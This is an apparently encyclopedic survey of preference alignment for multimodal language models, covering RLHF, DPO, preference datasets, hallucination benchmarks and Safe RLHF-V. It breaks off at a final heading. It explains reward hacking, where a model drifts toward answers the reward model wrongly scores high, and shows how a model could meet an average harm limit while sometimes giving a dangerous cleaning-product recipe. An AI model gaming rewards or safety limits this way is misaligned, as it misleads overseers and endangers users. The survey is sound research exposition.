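# Preference alignment of multimodal large language models: helpfulness, bias reduction and transfer across modalities

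## How multimodal language models are built and trained on preferences

A multimodal large language model (multimodal LLM) is a language model that takes images, video or sound as input as well as text, and answers mainly in text or speech. People use these models to read charts, describe photographs, search recordings or hold a spoken conversation with a phone. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, still images, video or speech. An omni-modal model handles text, images, video and audio in one system.

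Preference alignment is a late stage in training multimodal models. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people or another AI model mark the better one, and adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method comes from text-only chatbots. Researchers began applying it to multimodal models in 2023, mainly to stop them describing things that were not in the picture, and later to make them more helpful, safer and less biased. The method is harder to apply to pictures and sound than to text. Whoever judges an answer about a photograph has to check it against the photograph, and the training has to teach the model to do the same.

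### Encoder, connector and backbone

Most multimodal LLMs have three parts. An encoder turns an image or a sound into a sequence of vectors. A connector, also called a projector, adapter or merger, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The backbone, a language model first trained on text alone, processes the converted vectors together with the question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

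*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the open model LLaVA, which uses this design in its simplest form. The encoder is CLIP, a network pretrained to match pictures with captions, and the backbone is Vicuna, an open chatbot model. The connector is a single matrix W. It multiplies the image features Z that CLIP extracts to give H = W · Z, and each vector in H has the same length as one of Vicuna's word vectors. The backbone processes these vectors like extra words placed next to the question. Later connectors are somewhat more complex. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models in which a two-layer network compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token, and further connectors feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the backbone.

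The parts differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion, and trained only a connector of 50 million. The resulting model correctly answered 56.8% of the questions on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions about images. Without the images it still answered 42.3% correctly, compared with about 12% for random guessing. A strong language model can therefore answer many of these questions, or guess well, without seeing the images.

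Sound also enters the model through an encoder. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system in which an audio encoder produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds of sound, and a vision encoder handles images and video frames. Both feed one backbone, the "Thinker", which generates text. A second model, the "Talker", produces speech from the Thinker's text and internal representations. Because all inputs pass through one backbone, behaviour learned on images could plausibly also appear when the user speaks, though the separate encoders give reason to doubt this.

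Some newer models don't use separate encoders. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes "early-fusion" designs such as Chameleon, which adds 8,192 image tokens to its vocabulary and trains on text and images together from the start. The mathematics of preference training is the same with or without separate encoders, since it needs only the probability that the model assigns to an answer given its input.

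### The order of training

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of a multimodal LLM into pretraining, instruction tuning and alignment with human preference.

Pretraining connects the new modality to the backbone, typically using images with captions or speech with transcripts. The Qwen team first trained only Qwen3-VL's connector, on about 67 billion tokens, keeping the encoder and backbone frozen. It then trained all three on a little over two trillion more tokens, including plain text to preserve the backbone's language ability. The text guards against a problem that Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) report in *Projector Is All You Train*. In their models, which take 3D objects as input, training the backbone and connector together made the backbone's existing abilities drift. Training only the connector avoids this because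 the backbone stays frozen.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to respond to requests by training it to reproduce the answers in example conversations, token by token. The quality of the tuned model depends on who wrote those answers. For LLaVA, the text-only model GPT-4 wrote about 150,000 dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the images. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of these answers did not fit the image and that automatic filters could not easily remove them. A model trained on such answers learns to hallucinate, meaning that it makes statements the image does not support.

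Imitation has another limit that better data does not remove, because each example contains one answer and no information about what would have been worse. Comparisons between answers supply that information, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A person who could not write a good description of an X-ray may still be able to tell which of two is better, although even that may take an expert.

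This last stage was uncommon for some time. Yu and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most leading multimodal models had stopped at supervised fine-tuning. More recent models go further. Qwen3-VL's training ends with distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists mixed preference optimization, which combines imitation and preference losses, followed by general reinforcement learning and a separate "Alignment RL" stage. Some of the reinforcement learning in such models is not preference training in the strict sense, because it rewards answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and needs no judgement about which answer is nicer or more useful.

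### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of an input and two answers to it, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). For an image m and a question q, the pair is usually written (m, q, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. The notation includes the image because the text alone may not show which answer is better. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photograph shows a parked motorcycle with no rider. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version with improved fine-tuning answered that it was a man. A useful pair for this input would have "nobody is riding the motorcycle" as the chosen answer and either of the models' answers as the rejected one.

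To build their dataset, Sun and colleagues sampled answers from the fine-tuned model and asked crowdworkers which of two contained fewer hallucinations. The workers chose the more helpful answer only when the two tied on hallucinations. Putting accuracy ahead of helpfulness is a value judgement, which the model learns from the data. Ten thousand of these comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. Other projects have spent far more or used no human judges. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) mentions one dataset that occupied 58 annotators and experts for two months. For the Silkie dataset, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 multimodal models.

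Training needs a rule that connects such choices to a numerical score. Nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring one answer depends on the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid m, q) = \frac{e^{r(m,q,y_w)}}{e^{r(m,q,y_w)} + e^{r(m,q,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big)$$

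Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding the same amount to both rewards does not change it, and the derivation of DPO below relies on this. The formula also assumes that all judges share one underlying score for each answer and differ only by random noise. If two groups of people want different things from an answer, the model cannot represent the disagreement and fits a single compromise.

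### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known early use in chatbots is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI from the text-only model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then rank the model's outputs. They trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

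Sun and colleagues adapted the procedure to images in LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first multimodal model trained with it. Their reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned multimodal model, with a new final layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. Its loss on a preference pair, which follows from Bradley-Terry, is −log σ(r(m, q, y_w) − r(m, q, y_l)). The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer y_w well above the rejected answer y_l.

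In the next step the multimodal LLM generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the LLM, written π, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m,q)}\big(r(m,q,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,q)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the LLM from before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the LLM can drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. High scores then no longer indicate good answers, a failure called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues saw this in their first experiments, where the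 reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the new answers.

The standard algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a lot of memory because it keeps four networks loaded, namely the LLM, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model estimates how much reward to expect, so that an answer isn't favored just because the question was easy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same input and rates each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This saves the memory of one large network but usually requires many more samples per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

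### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective, reward minus KL penalty, and from the fact that its best solution has a known form. With the image m added to the question q, the optimal model is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid m,q) = \frac{1}{Z(m,q)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\; e^{\,r(m,q,y)/\beta}$$

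The optimal model scales the reference model's probability for each answer up or down according to the reward. The partition function Z(m, q) is the sum of these scaled values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is infeasible in practice because the sum runs over every possible answer.

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

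$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers respond to the same image and the same question, so the term β log Z(m, q) is identical for both and the subtraction removes it. (It would not vanish in a comparison between two different images, which matters for later loss terms that contrast images.) What remains contains only quantities that a computer can calculate. Putting the model under training, π_θ, in place of the optimal one gives the DPO loss, here in the multimodal form that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write out:

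$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid m,q)}\right)$$

Suppose that β is 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues use, and that after some training the log-ratio to the reference model is +2 for the chosen answer ("nobody is riding the motorcycle") and −3 for the rejected one ("the rider is a woman"). The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and about one twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47. At the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about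 0.69.

So a large change to the model moved the implied preference only from 50% to 62%. To reach 90% at this β, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. A higher β would require a smaller change, which is how β keeps the model close to its reference, as in RLHF. A pair also has more influence on training when the model is more wrong about it. The pair in the example has a weight of 0.38, but if the log-ratios were reversed, with −3 for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one, the weight would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

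The loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same margin as +2 and −3, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, and Wang and colleagues observed that this often happens. The loss also does not require the difference between the two answers to come from the image. If chosen answers in the dataset tend to be longer or more cautious than rejected ones, the model can lower its loss by learning that style.

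In experiments on text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO in controlling sentiment, summarizing and conversing. DPO is also much simpler to run, which partly explains its popularity in multimodal work. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL's developers used DPO, and Llama 4's combined it with reinforcement learning. The main argument for keeping reinforcement learning is that DPO normally trains on a fixed set of answers, which resemble the model's own output less and less as training proceeds. *DeepSeekMath* provides some evidence for this argument, from a related method on a small mathematics model. Training on fresh answers and on old ones gave similar results early on, but fresh answers gave clearly better results later.

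### What "alignment" and "bias" refer to

The literature uses "alignment" in at least three senses. The first is matching representations, so that the backbone can use the vectors for a picture of a dog as it uses the word "dog". The Qwen team uses this sense when it calls the first stage of Qwen3-VL's pretraining "Vision-Language Alignment", a stage that involves no preferences. The second is training a model to give the answers that people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues specified that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with human values in general. The third is safety, which includes refusing a harmful request even when part of it is hidden in an image. An and colleagues describe preference datasets made for safety, some of which label helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two can conflict.

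These meanings of "alignment" are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues attribute hallucination to "misalignment" between image and text, and try to reduce it by aligning the model with human preferences. This may well work, but better answers after preference training do not prove that the image representations have improved, because the model may only have learned to be more cautious.

"Bias" can mean either social bias or modality bias. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people according to gender, race, disability, accent or similar traits. Modality bias is reliance on one input, usually the text, when another holds the evidence. Wang and colleagues mean modality bias when they write that their method reduces "language biases". GLM-5.2's score of 42.3% without images does not by itself show modality bias, since some questions can be answered from general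 knowledge. The bias appears when the picture contradicts what the text suggests and the model follows the text.

A model asked about the rider in a photograph of a parked motorcycle with no rider can show both modality bias and social bias. If it names any rider at all, it has relied on the question rather than the photograph, which is modality bias. If it says "a man" for motorcycles and "a woman" for prams, whatever the pictures contain, it also shows social bias. Training that corrects modality bias would remove the invented rider, but would not necessarily change how the model describes a real one. Early evidence from text models suggests that general preference training does not remove social bias by itself either. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on either of the two social-bias tests that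 Ouyang and colleagues ran.

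## What counts as a helpful answer about an image

Whoever compares the two answers in a preference pair decides what the model learns to treat as helpful. The criteria researchers use for answers about images can be grouped into four. The answer should address the user's question, be grounded (the image supports what it states), include everything the user needs, and make its point quick to find. These criteria can conflict, and each way of making preference data favours some of them over others.

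### How the demands conflict

Suppose a user photographs a kitchen table and asks whether anything on it is dangerous for a dog. The table holds a loaf of bread, a bowl of grapes and, partly behind a kettle, a bar of dark chocolate. Grapes and chocolate can both poison dogs. One model answers "Yes, the grapes", which is grounded and clear but misses the chocolate. Another warns about the grapes, the chocolate and onions that aren't in the photo. A third describes every object correctly but never mentions the dog.

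A judge who counts hallucinations has to prefer the short answer, which misses the chocolate, to the one that invents onions. The dog's owner would probably prefer the answer with the onions, since looking for onions that aren't there takes a few seconds, while missing the chocolate could kill the dog. If the user had asked for an inventory for an insurance claim, the invented object might be the worse mistake. How much an error matters depends on the user's purpose, but a dataset with one overall preference per pair usually applies the same priorities to every question.

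Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) point out in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that reducing hallucination does not necessarily make a model more helpful. Models hallucinate more in long captions than in short ones, so a model can improve its hallucination score by describing less. They therefore also measured recall, the share of the objects known to be in an image that the model mentions in a full caption.

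Faulty tests can exaggerate the conflict. In MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test, a text-only version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and a short list of objects. Amirloo and colleagues at Apple found that GPT-4 sometimes marked correct answers as hallucinations because they contained more detail than the reference. If the reference for the kitchen photograph listed only the grapes, a model that mentioned the chocolate could lose marks for it. The researchers made a variant, MMHalBench-V, in which GPT-4o also receives the image. They also reviewed 100 apparent errors on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if particular objects are present, and found that the official answer was wrong or disputable in as many as 20.

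### How people and models make preference pairs

The crowdworkers for LLaVA-RLHF judged each answer as a whole, so their labels do not show which sentence was wrong. The workers can also make mistakes, for example by missing the half-hidden chocolate and marking a true statement as invented. The reward model has the same difficulty, so Sun and colleagues gave it extra facts, such as image captions and the correct options of multiple-choice questions. They call this "factually augmented" RLHF and report that it reduced reward hacking. It helps most with errors that the captions cover.

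RLHF-V has human annotators rewrite the faulty parts of a model's answer instead of ranking answers. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. Training then gives extra weight to the words that changed. In the kitchen example, the annotator would delete only the mention of onions, so the two answers would differ only in the error. The dataset has only about 5,700 examples. It is probably biased towards answers that leave things out, because people correcting a text notice false statements more easily than omissions.

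GPT-4V rated the answers in VLFeedback, the dataset used to train Silkie, for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. This made it possible to collect 80,000 examples, with questions from nine sources. But GPT-4V also produced about 37% of the answers, and it may favour its own style. It also makes the kind of mistake it was meant to detect. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, 30.7% of its answers contained a hallucination, according to figures listed in *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

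POVID uses existing answers as the chosen ones and creates the rejected ones by using GPT-4V to insert mistakes. No one has to rank answers, but the method relies on the originals being correct. They come from LLaVA's instruction data, so some chosen answers may contain hallucinations too.

As Amirloo and colleagues describe it, RLAIF-V has a model verify each statement in an answer, then combines the results into one score. Checking whether there are onions on a table is easier than grading a whole paragraph, so a weaker model can act as judge. But the score does not easily capture what an answer leaves out, so "Yes, the grapes" could score well because its only claim is true.

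MM-RLHF returned to human labels on a much larger scale, with about 120,000 comparisons. More labels reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not the effect of habits or instructions that all annotators share. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators labeled safety data inconsistently because they focused on different parts of an image and interpreted it differently.

Pairs can also come from questions with known answers, such as problems in geometry or chart reading. The model attempts each question several times, and a program treats attempts with the right result as chosen and the others as rejected. This is the main kind of data for mixed preference optimization (MPO), which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, used to train a family of open models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The MPO loss has three weighted parts:

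$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_p + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_q + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

The preference loss L_p is the DPO loss. The quality loss L_q classifies each answer separately as good or bad, and the generation loss L_g trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer. DPO alone does not prevent the probability of the chosen answer from falling, but L_g grows whenever it does.

Labels based on correctness are easy to produce and do not depend on anyone's taste. However, a correct answer that the model guessed, for example from the wording of the question, gets the same label as one it read from the image. The labels also do not measure tone, clarity or useful detail.

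### Apple's comparison of datasets and methods

Developers had tested these datasets on different models with different training methods, so their published results were hard to compare. Amirloo and colleagues removed most of the differences by training one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, with DPO on 5,000 examples from each of three datasets. In the table below, higher scores are better in every column. MMHalBench-V measures hallucination in answers to open questions, and LLaVA-Bench measures the general quality of free-form answers.

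| Training data | POPE | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Recall of objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| POVID | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

Training on RLHF-V's human corrections gave the best result on MMHalBench-V and the worst on everything else. The model hallucinated less, but it also mentioned fewer objects and gave clearly worse free-form answers. The experiment used ordinary DPO without RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected words, so it tests the data, not the complete method.

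By contrast, training on all 80,000 VLFeedback examples raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 90.6 but lowered the POPE score to 81.8. A model nearly five times as large without this training scored 88.4 on LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4V chose the preferred answers in VLFeedback and GPT-4 normally scores LLaVA-Bench, so part of the gain may reflect similarities in how the two models judge answers.

The Apple team also tested whether the chosen answers need to come from a strong model. They compared answers from GPT-4V with answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained, and created the rejected answers by adding errors to the chosen ones. Training with the LLaVA answers worked slightly better, giving a LLaVA-Bench score of 88.6 compared with 86.8, with almost no difference in hallucination. GPT-4V still contributed to the LLaVA set, which used answers it had ranked above those of other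 models.

The team also made preference pairs without a judge, using a method called bias-driven hallucination sampling. It hides about 99% of the image features and has the model rewrite parts of a correct answer. With so little of the image available, the model fills the gaps with guesses, which make realistic rejected answers. Training on 5,000 of these pairs raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 86.3 and recall to 75.6%, but left the MMHalBench-V score at 2.71, about where it started. When the model produced new rejected answers throughout training, that score rose to 2.99.

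This last result matters for the choice between offline training, which uses a fixed set of answers, and online training, in which the current model writes new answers for a judge to compare. With the images and questions from RLHF-V and a larger LLaVA model as the judge, online and offline DPO scored almost the same on MMHalBench-V (3.27 and 3.26). But online DPO scored 79.7 on LLaVA-Bench, close to the model's score before preference training, while offline DPO scored 70.6. So the model could hallucinate less without becoming much less helpful. Offline DPO's loss of helpfulness came largely from the answers in the dataset, which other, mostly older models had written before people corrected them.

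With POVID's questions, offline DPO was better on hallucination and online DPO was better on free-form answers, while a mixture of the two did well on both. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model did not reliably beat ordinary DPO, and it failed completely when the reward model was trained on POVID.

The reward models also showed how much the construction of a dataset can matter. One trained on RLHF-V scored the better answer higher in only 12% of POVID's pairs, and one trained on POVID did so in 24% of RLHF-V's. Guessing would give 50%. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to recognize the unedited answer, which is the better one in POVID but the worse one in RLHF-V.

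### Newer methods and the loss of general ability

The models in Apple's study are now old, and later work has aimed at more than hallucination. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs according to how well an answer fulfils the instruction. Several models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, answered questions from existing datasets, sometimes with a blurred or noisy image, and a reviser model then criticized and improved the answers. A verifier model compared each result with a reference answer. To pass, an answer had to imply the reference, include its important details, avoid contradicting it and follow the instruction. Each pair has a passing answer as the chosen response and a failing answer as the rejected one. Questions with no passing answer went through two further rounds,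 first with improved models and then with the reference as a hint, which brought the total to 89,000 pairs.

Training Qwen2-VL-7B on these pairs improved its results in tests of hallucination, general visual questions and reading text in images. The method still relies on a judgement about what users want. Its developers consider "Yes" a less satisfactory answer to "Is there a cat in the image?" than a sentence locating a grey cat in the lower left corner. The longer answer lets the user check the claim, but someone sorting hundreds of photographs might prefer "Yes".

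Other training methods shorten answers. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, found that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-VL models give shorter and often incomplete answers, even as the reward for accuracy rose. They added a penalty that applies only to wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question. If the shortest correct answer has 40 tokens, a wrong answer of 25 tokens loses reward for the 15-token difference, up to a limit. The penalty stabilized answer length during training.

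Qiu and colleagues measured a broader problem, the loss of abilities that the preference data did not target. They compared models before preference training, after ordinary DPO and after their own variant, difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO). They trained on 180,000 pairs from the BPO dataset, whose rejected answers come from weakened images and deliberately inserted errors. The GQA benchmark tests reasoning about everyday images and mostly requires short answers.

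| Model | AMBER: answers with hallucinations (%) | AMBER: objects covered (%) | GQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| with DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 45.3 | 70.5 |
| with DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 80.0 |
| with DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 55.0 | 72.9 |
| with DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 73.7 |

DPO improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's free-form answers but lowered its GQA score by almost 17 points. Format may explain some of this drop, since a model that has learned to write full sentences can lose marks on a test that expects one word. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the model's score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, also fell from 66.1 to 57.8. The loss depends on the training data. With 10,000 pairs, the same model still scored 59.8 on GQA using VLFeedback and 60.7 using LLaVA-RLHF.

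Qiu and colleagues attribute the damage to easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. The model keeps increasing its margin on these pairs and learns less from those with subtle differences. DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is from two existing models. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA assigns each answer a probability. The method combines the gaps between the chosen and rejected answers into a factor between 1 and 2 that multiplies β, the setting that keeps a model close to its reference. Easy pairs get a larger β, so they stop influencing the model sooner. With β at 0.2, the model reaches an implied preference of 90% at a log-ratio difference of about 5.5 on the easiest pairs, compared with about 11 on the hardest.

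Deleting the easiest half of the data worked less well, with a GQA score of 56.3. The hardest pairs are not ideal either, because some of their rejected answers are correct. In a separate test of training on one quarter of the data at a time, the hardest quarter did not reduce hallucination the most.

DA-DPO recovered most of the lost GQA points in both models, but it did not solve the problem of less complete descriptions. LLaVA-OneVision, the stronger model, covered 74.8% of the objects before training and 64.1% after DA-DPO, and its LLaVA-Bench score fell by more than six points. Its hallucination rate therefore probably fell partly because its descriptions became shorter or more cautious. Similarly, in Apple's study, none of the three public datasets improved LLaVA-1.6 on MM-Vet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, although earlier work had reported gains for the weaker LLaVA-1.5.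 Preference data that help a weak model may do little for a stronger one, and can make it worse.

### What developers of current open models do

Developers of recent open models use preferences at several points in training and combine them with correctness checks. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, reward models filtered the example answers for supervised fine-tuning by correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. For questions about images, the reward models also assessed whether the answer interpreted and used the visual information accurately. These criteria, which are close to the four demands above, determined which answers the model imitated before reinforcement learning began.

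Qwen3-VL's later "General RL" stage rewards following instructions and matching human preferences. Here, human preferences means helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style. For the text-only Qwen3, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists helpfulness, engagement and style under human preferences, but not factual accuracy. In Qwen3-VL's training, programs check whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the output follows a required format. For the rest, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 compares the answer with a reference and scores it on several criteria. The reference makes judging easier, but a judge from the same family as the trained model may miss the same errors.

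The same stage is also meant to correct false expectations that the model picked up during fine-tuning. The Qwen team added tasks that trigger them, such as counting objects that appear in unusual numbers and reading difficult clock faces, where the obvious guess is wrong. For its reasoning examples, the team also discarded visual mathematics problems that a text-only Qwen3 model could solve without the image. This removes some lucky guesses that correctness labels would otherwise reward.

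Wang, Gao and colleagues trained InternVL3.5 with a two-step method they call Cascade RL. They first applied MPO to about 200,000 existing pairs, then used online reinforcement learning on about 70,000 questions, many of which they selected because the model answered them correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. A model learns little from questions it always or never gets right, since all its attempts receive the same reward. The offline step takes little compute because several models can train on the same answers, and it gives the online step a better starting point.

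InternVL3.5's gains were mainly in reasoning. On MMMU, the older form of MMMU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.4, compared with 62.7 for its predecessor, though the backbone and other training data had also changed. The largest version scored only 57.3 on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model reasons from what the image contains, and its developers call this a remaining weakness. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL of similar size scored 66.7. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to either preference stage, but training for correct results clearly did not make InternVL3.5 equally strong at grounding.

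NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model for text, images, video and audio, still uses this approach. Its reinforcement learning begins with MPO on images, using DPO and the quality loss, with labels that depend only on whether the outcome is correct. Four more stages follow, for text, images, all modalities together and text again. "Preference optimization" in such a model therefore often uses no human preferences, and judgements about what users find helpful have to come in at other stages.

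### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate rewards

For some requests, helpfulness conflicts with safety, and a model should not simply do what the user asks. Suppose a user photographs the bottles under a sink and asks which ones to mix for the strongest cleaner. Mixing bleach with some other cleaners releases toxic gas. The model could give a dangerous recipe, refuse, or explain the danger and suggest a safe alternative.

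Developers can handle the conflict by subtracting a harm penalty, weighted by a fixed λ, from the reward for helpfulness. Suppose the recipe scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, the explanation scores 3 and −1, and the refusal scores 0 and −2, where a negative harm score means the answer is safe. With λ = 0.5, the recipe scores highest overall, with 4 points against 3.5 for the explanation. With λ = 5, the refusal scores highest, with 10 against 8 for the explanation. The explanation scores highest only in a range between these weights, and developers do not know in advance where that range lies.

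The text-only method *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead uses two models, a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model trained on judgements of harm. Training maximizes the reward while keeping the cost below a limit. A limit of zero rules out the recipe, and the explanation gets a higher reward than the refusal because it is more helpful. Once an answer's cost is below the limit, lowering it further adds no reward, so training does not encourage the model to refuse more than necessary.

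Ji and colleagues adapted this method to images. They first needed suitable data, because the pictures in existing safety datasets often made little difference to how safely a model answered. On one such dataset, SPA-VL, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of the prompts without the image and 10.8% with it. On their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, the figures were 3.6% and 27.6%. Each pair of answers in BeaverTails-V has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, so the more helpful answer can be the less safe one. Safety is scored from −3 to 3, and a bare refusal scores 0 or 1, below an answer that warns the user and explains why.

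Training adjusts λ automatically. With J_R as the average reward and J_C as the average cost, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit, so unsafe answers lose more reward, and falls when the cost is below the limit, so helpfulness counts for more. In multimodal models, plain updates to λ could make training collapse, so Ji and colleagues set a maximum for it. In their runs, λ rose quickly to the maximum, fluctuated while the model adapted, and then fell towards zero as unsafe answers became rare.

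They compared the adaptive λ with fixed values on Qwen2-VL-7B. With a fixed λ, the results depended heavily on the chosen value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive λ, the trained model won about 70% of comparisons with the original on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value. The main advantage over a combined score is therefore that developers can set a limit on harm without finding the right weight by trial and error.

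Using separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, as Safe RLHF-V does, does not give the highest score on either goal. In tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on BeaverTails-V, a version trained only for safety with PPO won 95.7% of the safety comparisons against the original model. Safe RLHF-V won 57.9% of the safety comparisons and 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons. Training with DPO on the helpfulness labels alone made the model less safe, and it won only 23.5% of the safety comparisons. GPT-4o judged all of these comparisons, so the results also depend on how it rates safety and usefulness.

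A limit on cost protects users only to the extent that the cost model recognizes harm, and harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model agreed with 82.2% of the helpfulness labels, while the cost model agreed with 54.5% of the safety labels, little better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, agreement rose to 86.3% for helpfulness and 80.4% for safety.

The limit also applies to the average cost, because guaranteeing the safety of every possible answer is too difficult. In the example with the cleaning products, a model could give the dangerous recipe a third of the time and the explanation otherwise. Its average cost would be exactly zero and its average helpfulness 3.67, higher than the 3 it would get from always explaining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods for text models that try to address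 this problem. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee designed to hold with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

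## Preference training that ignores the image

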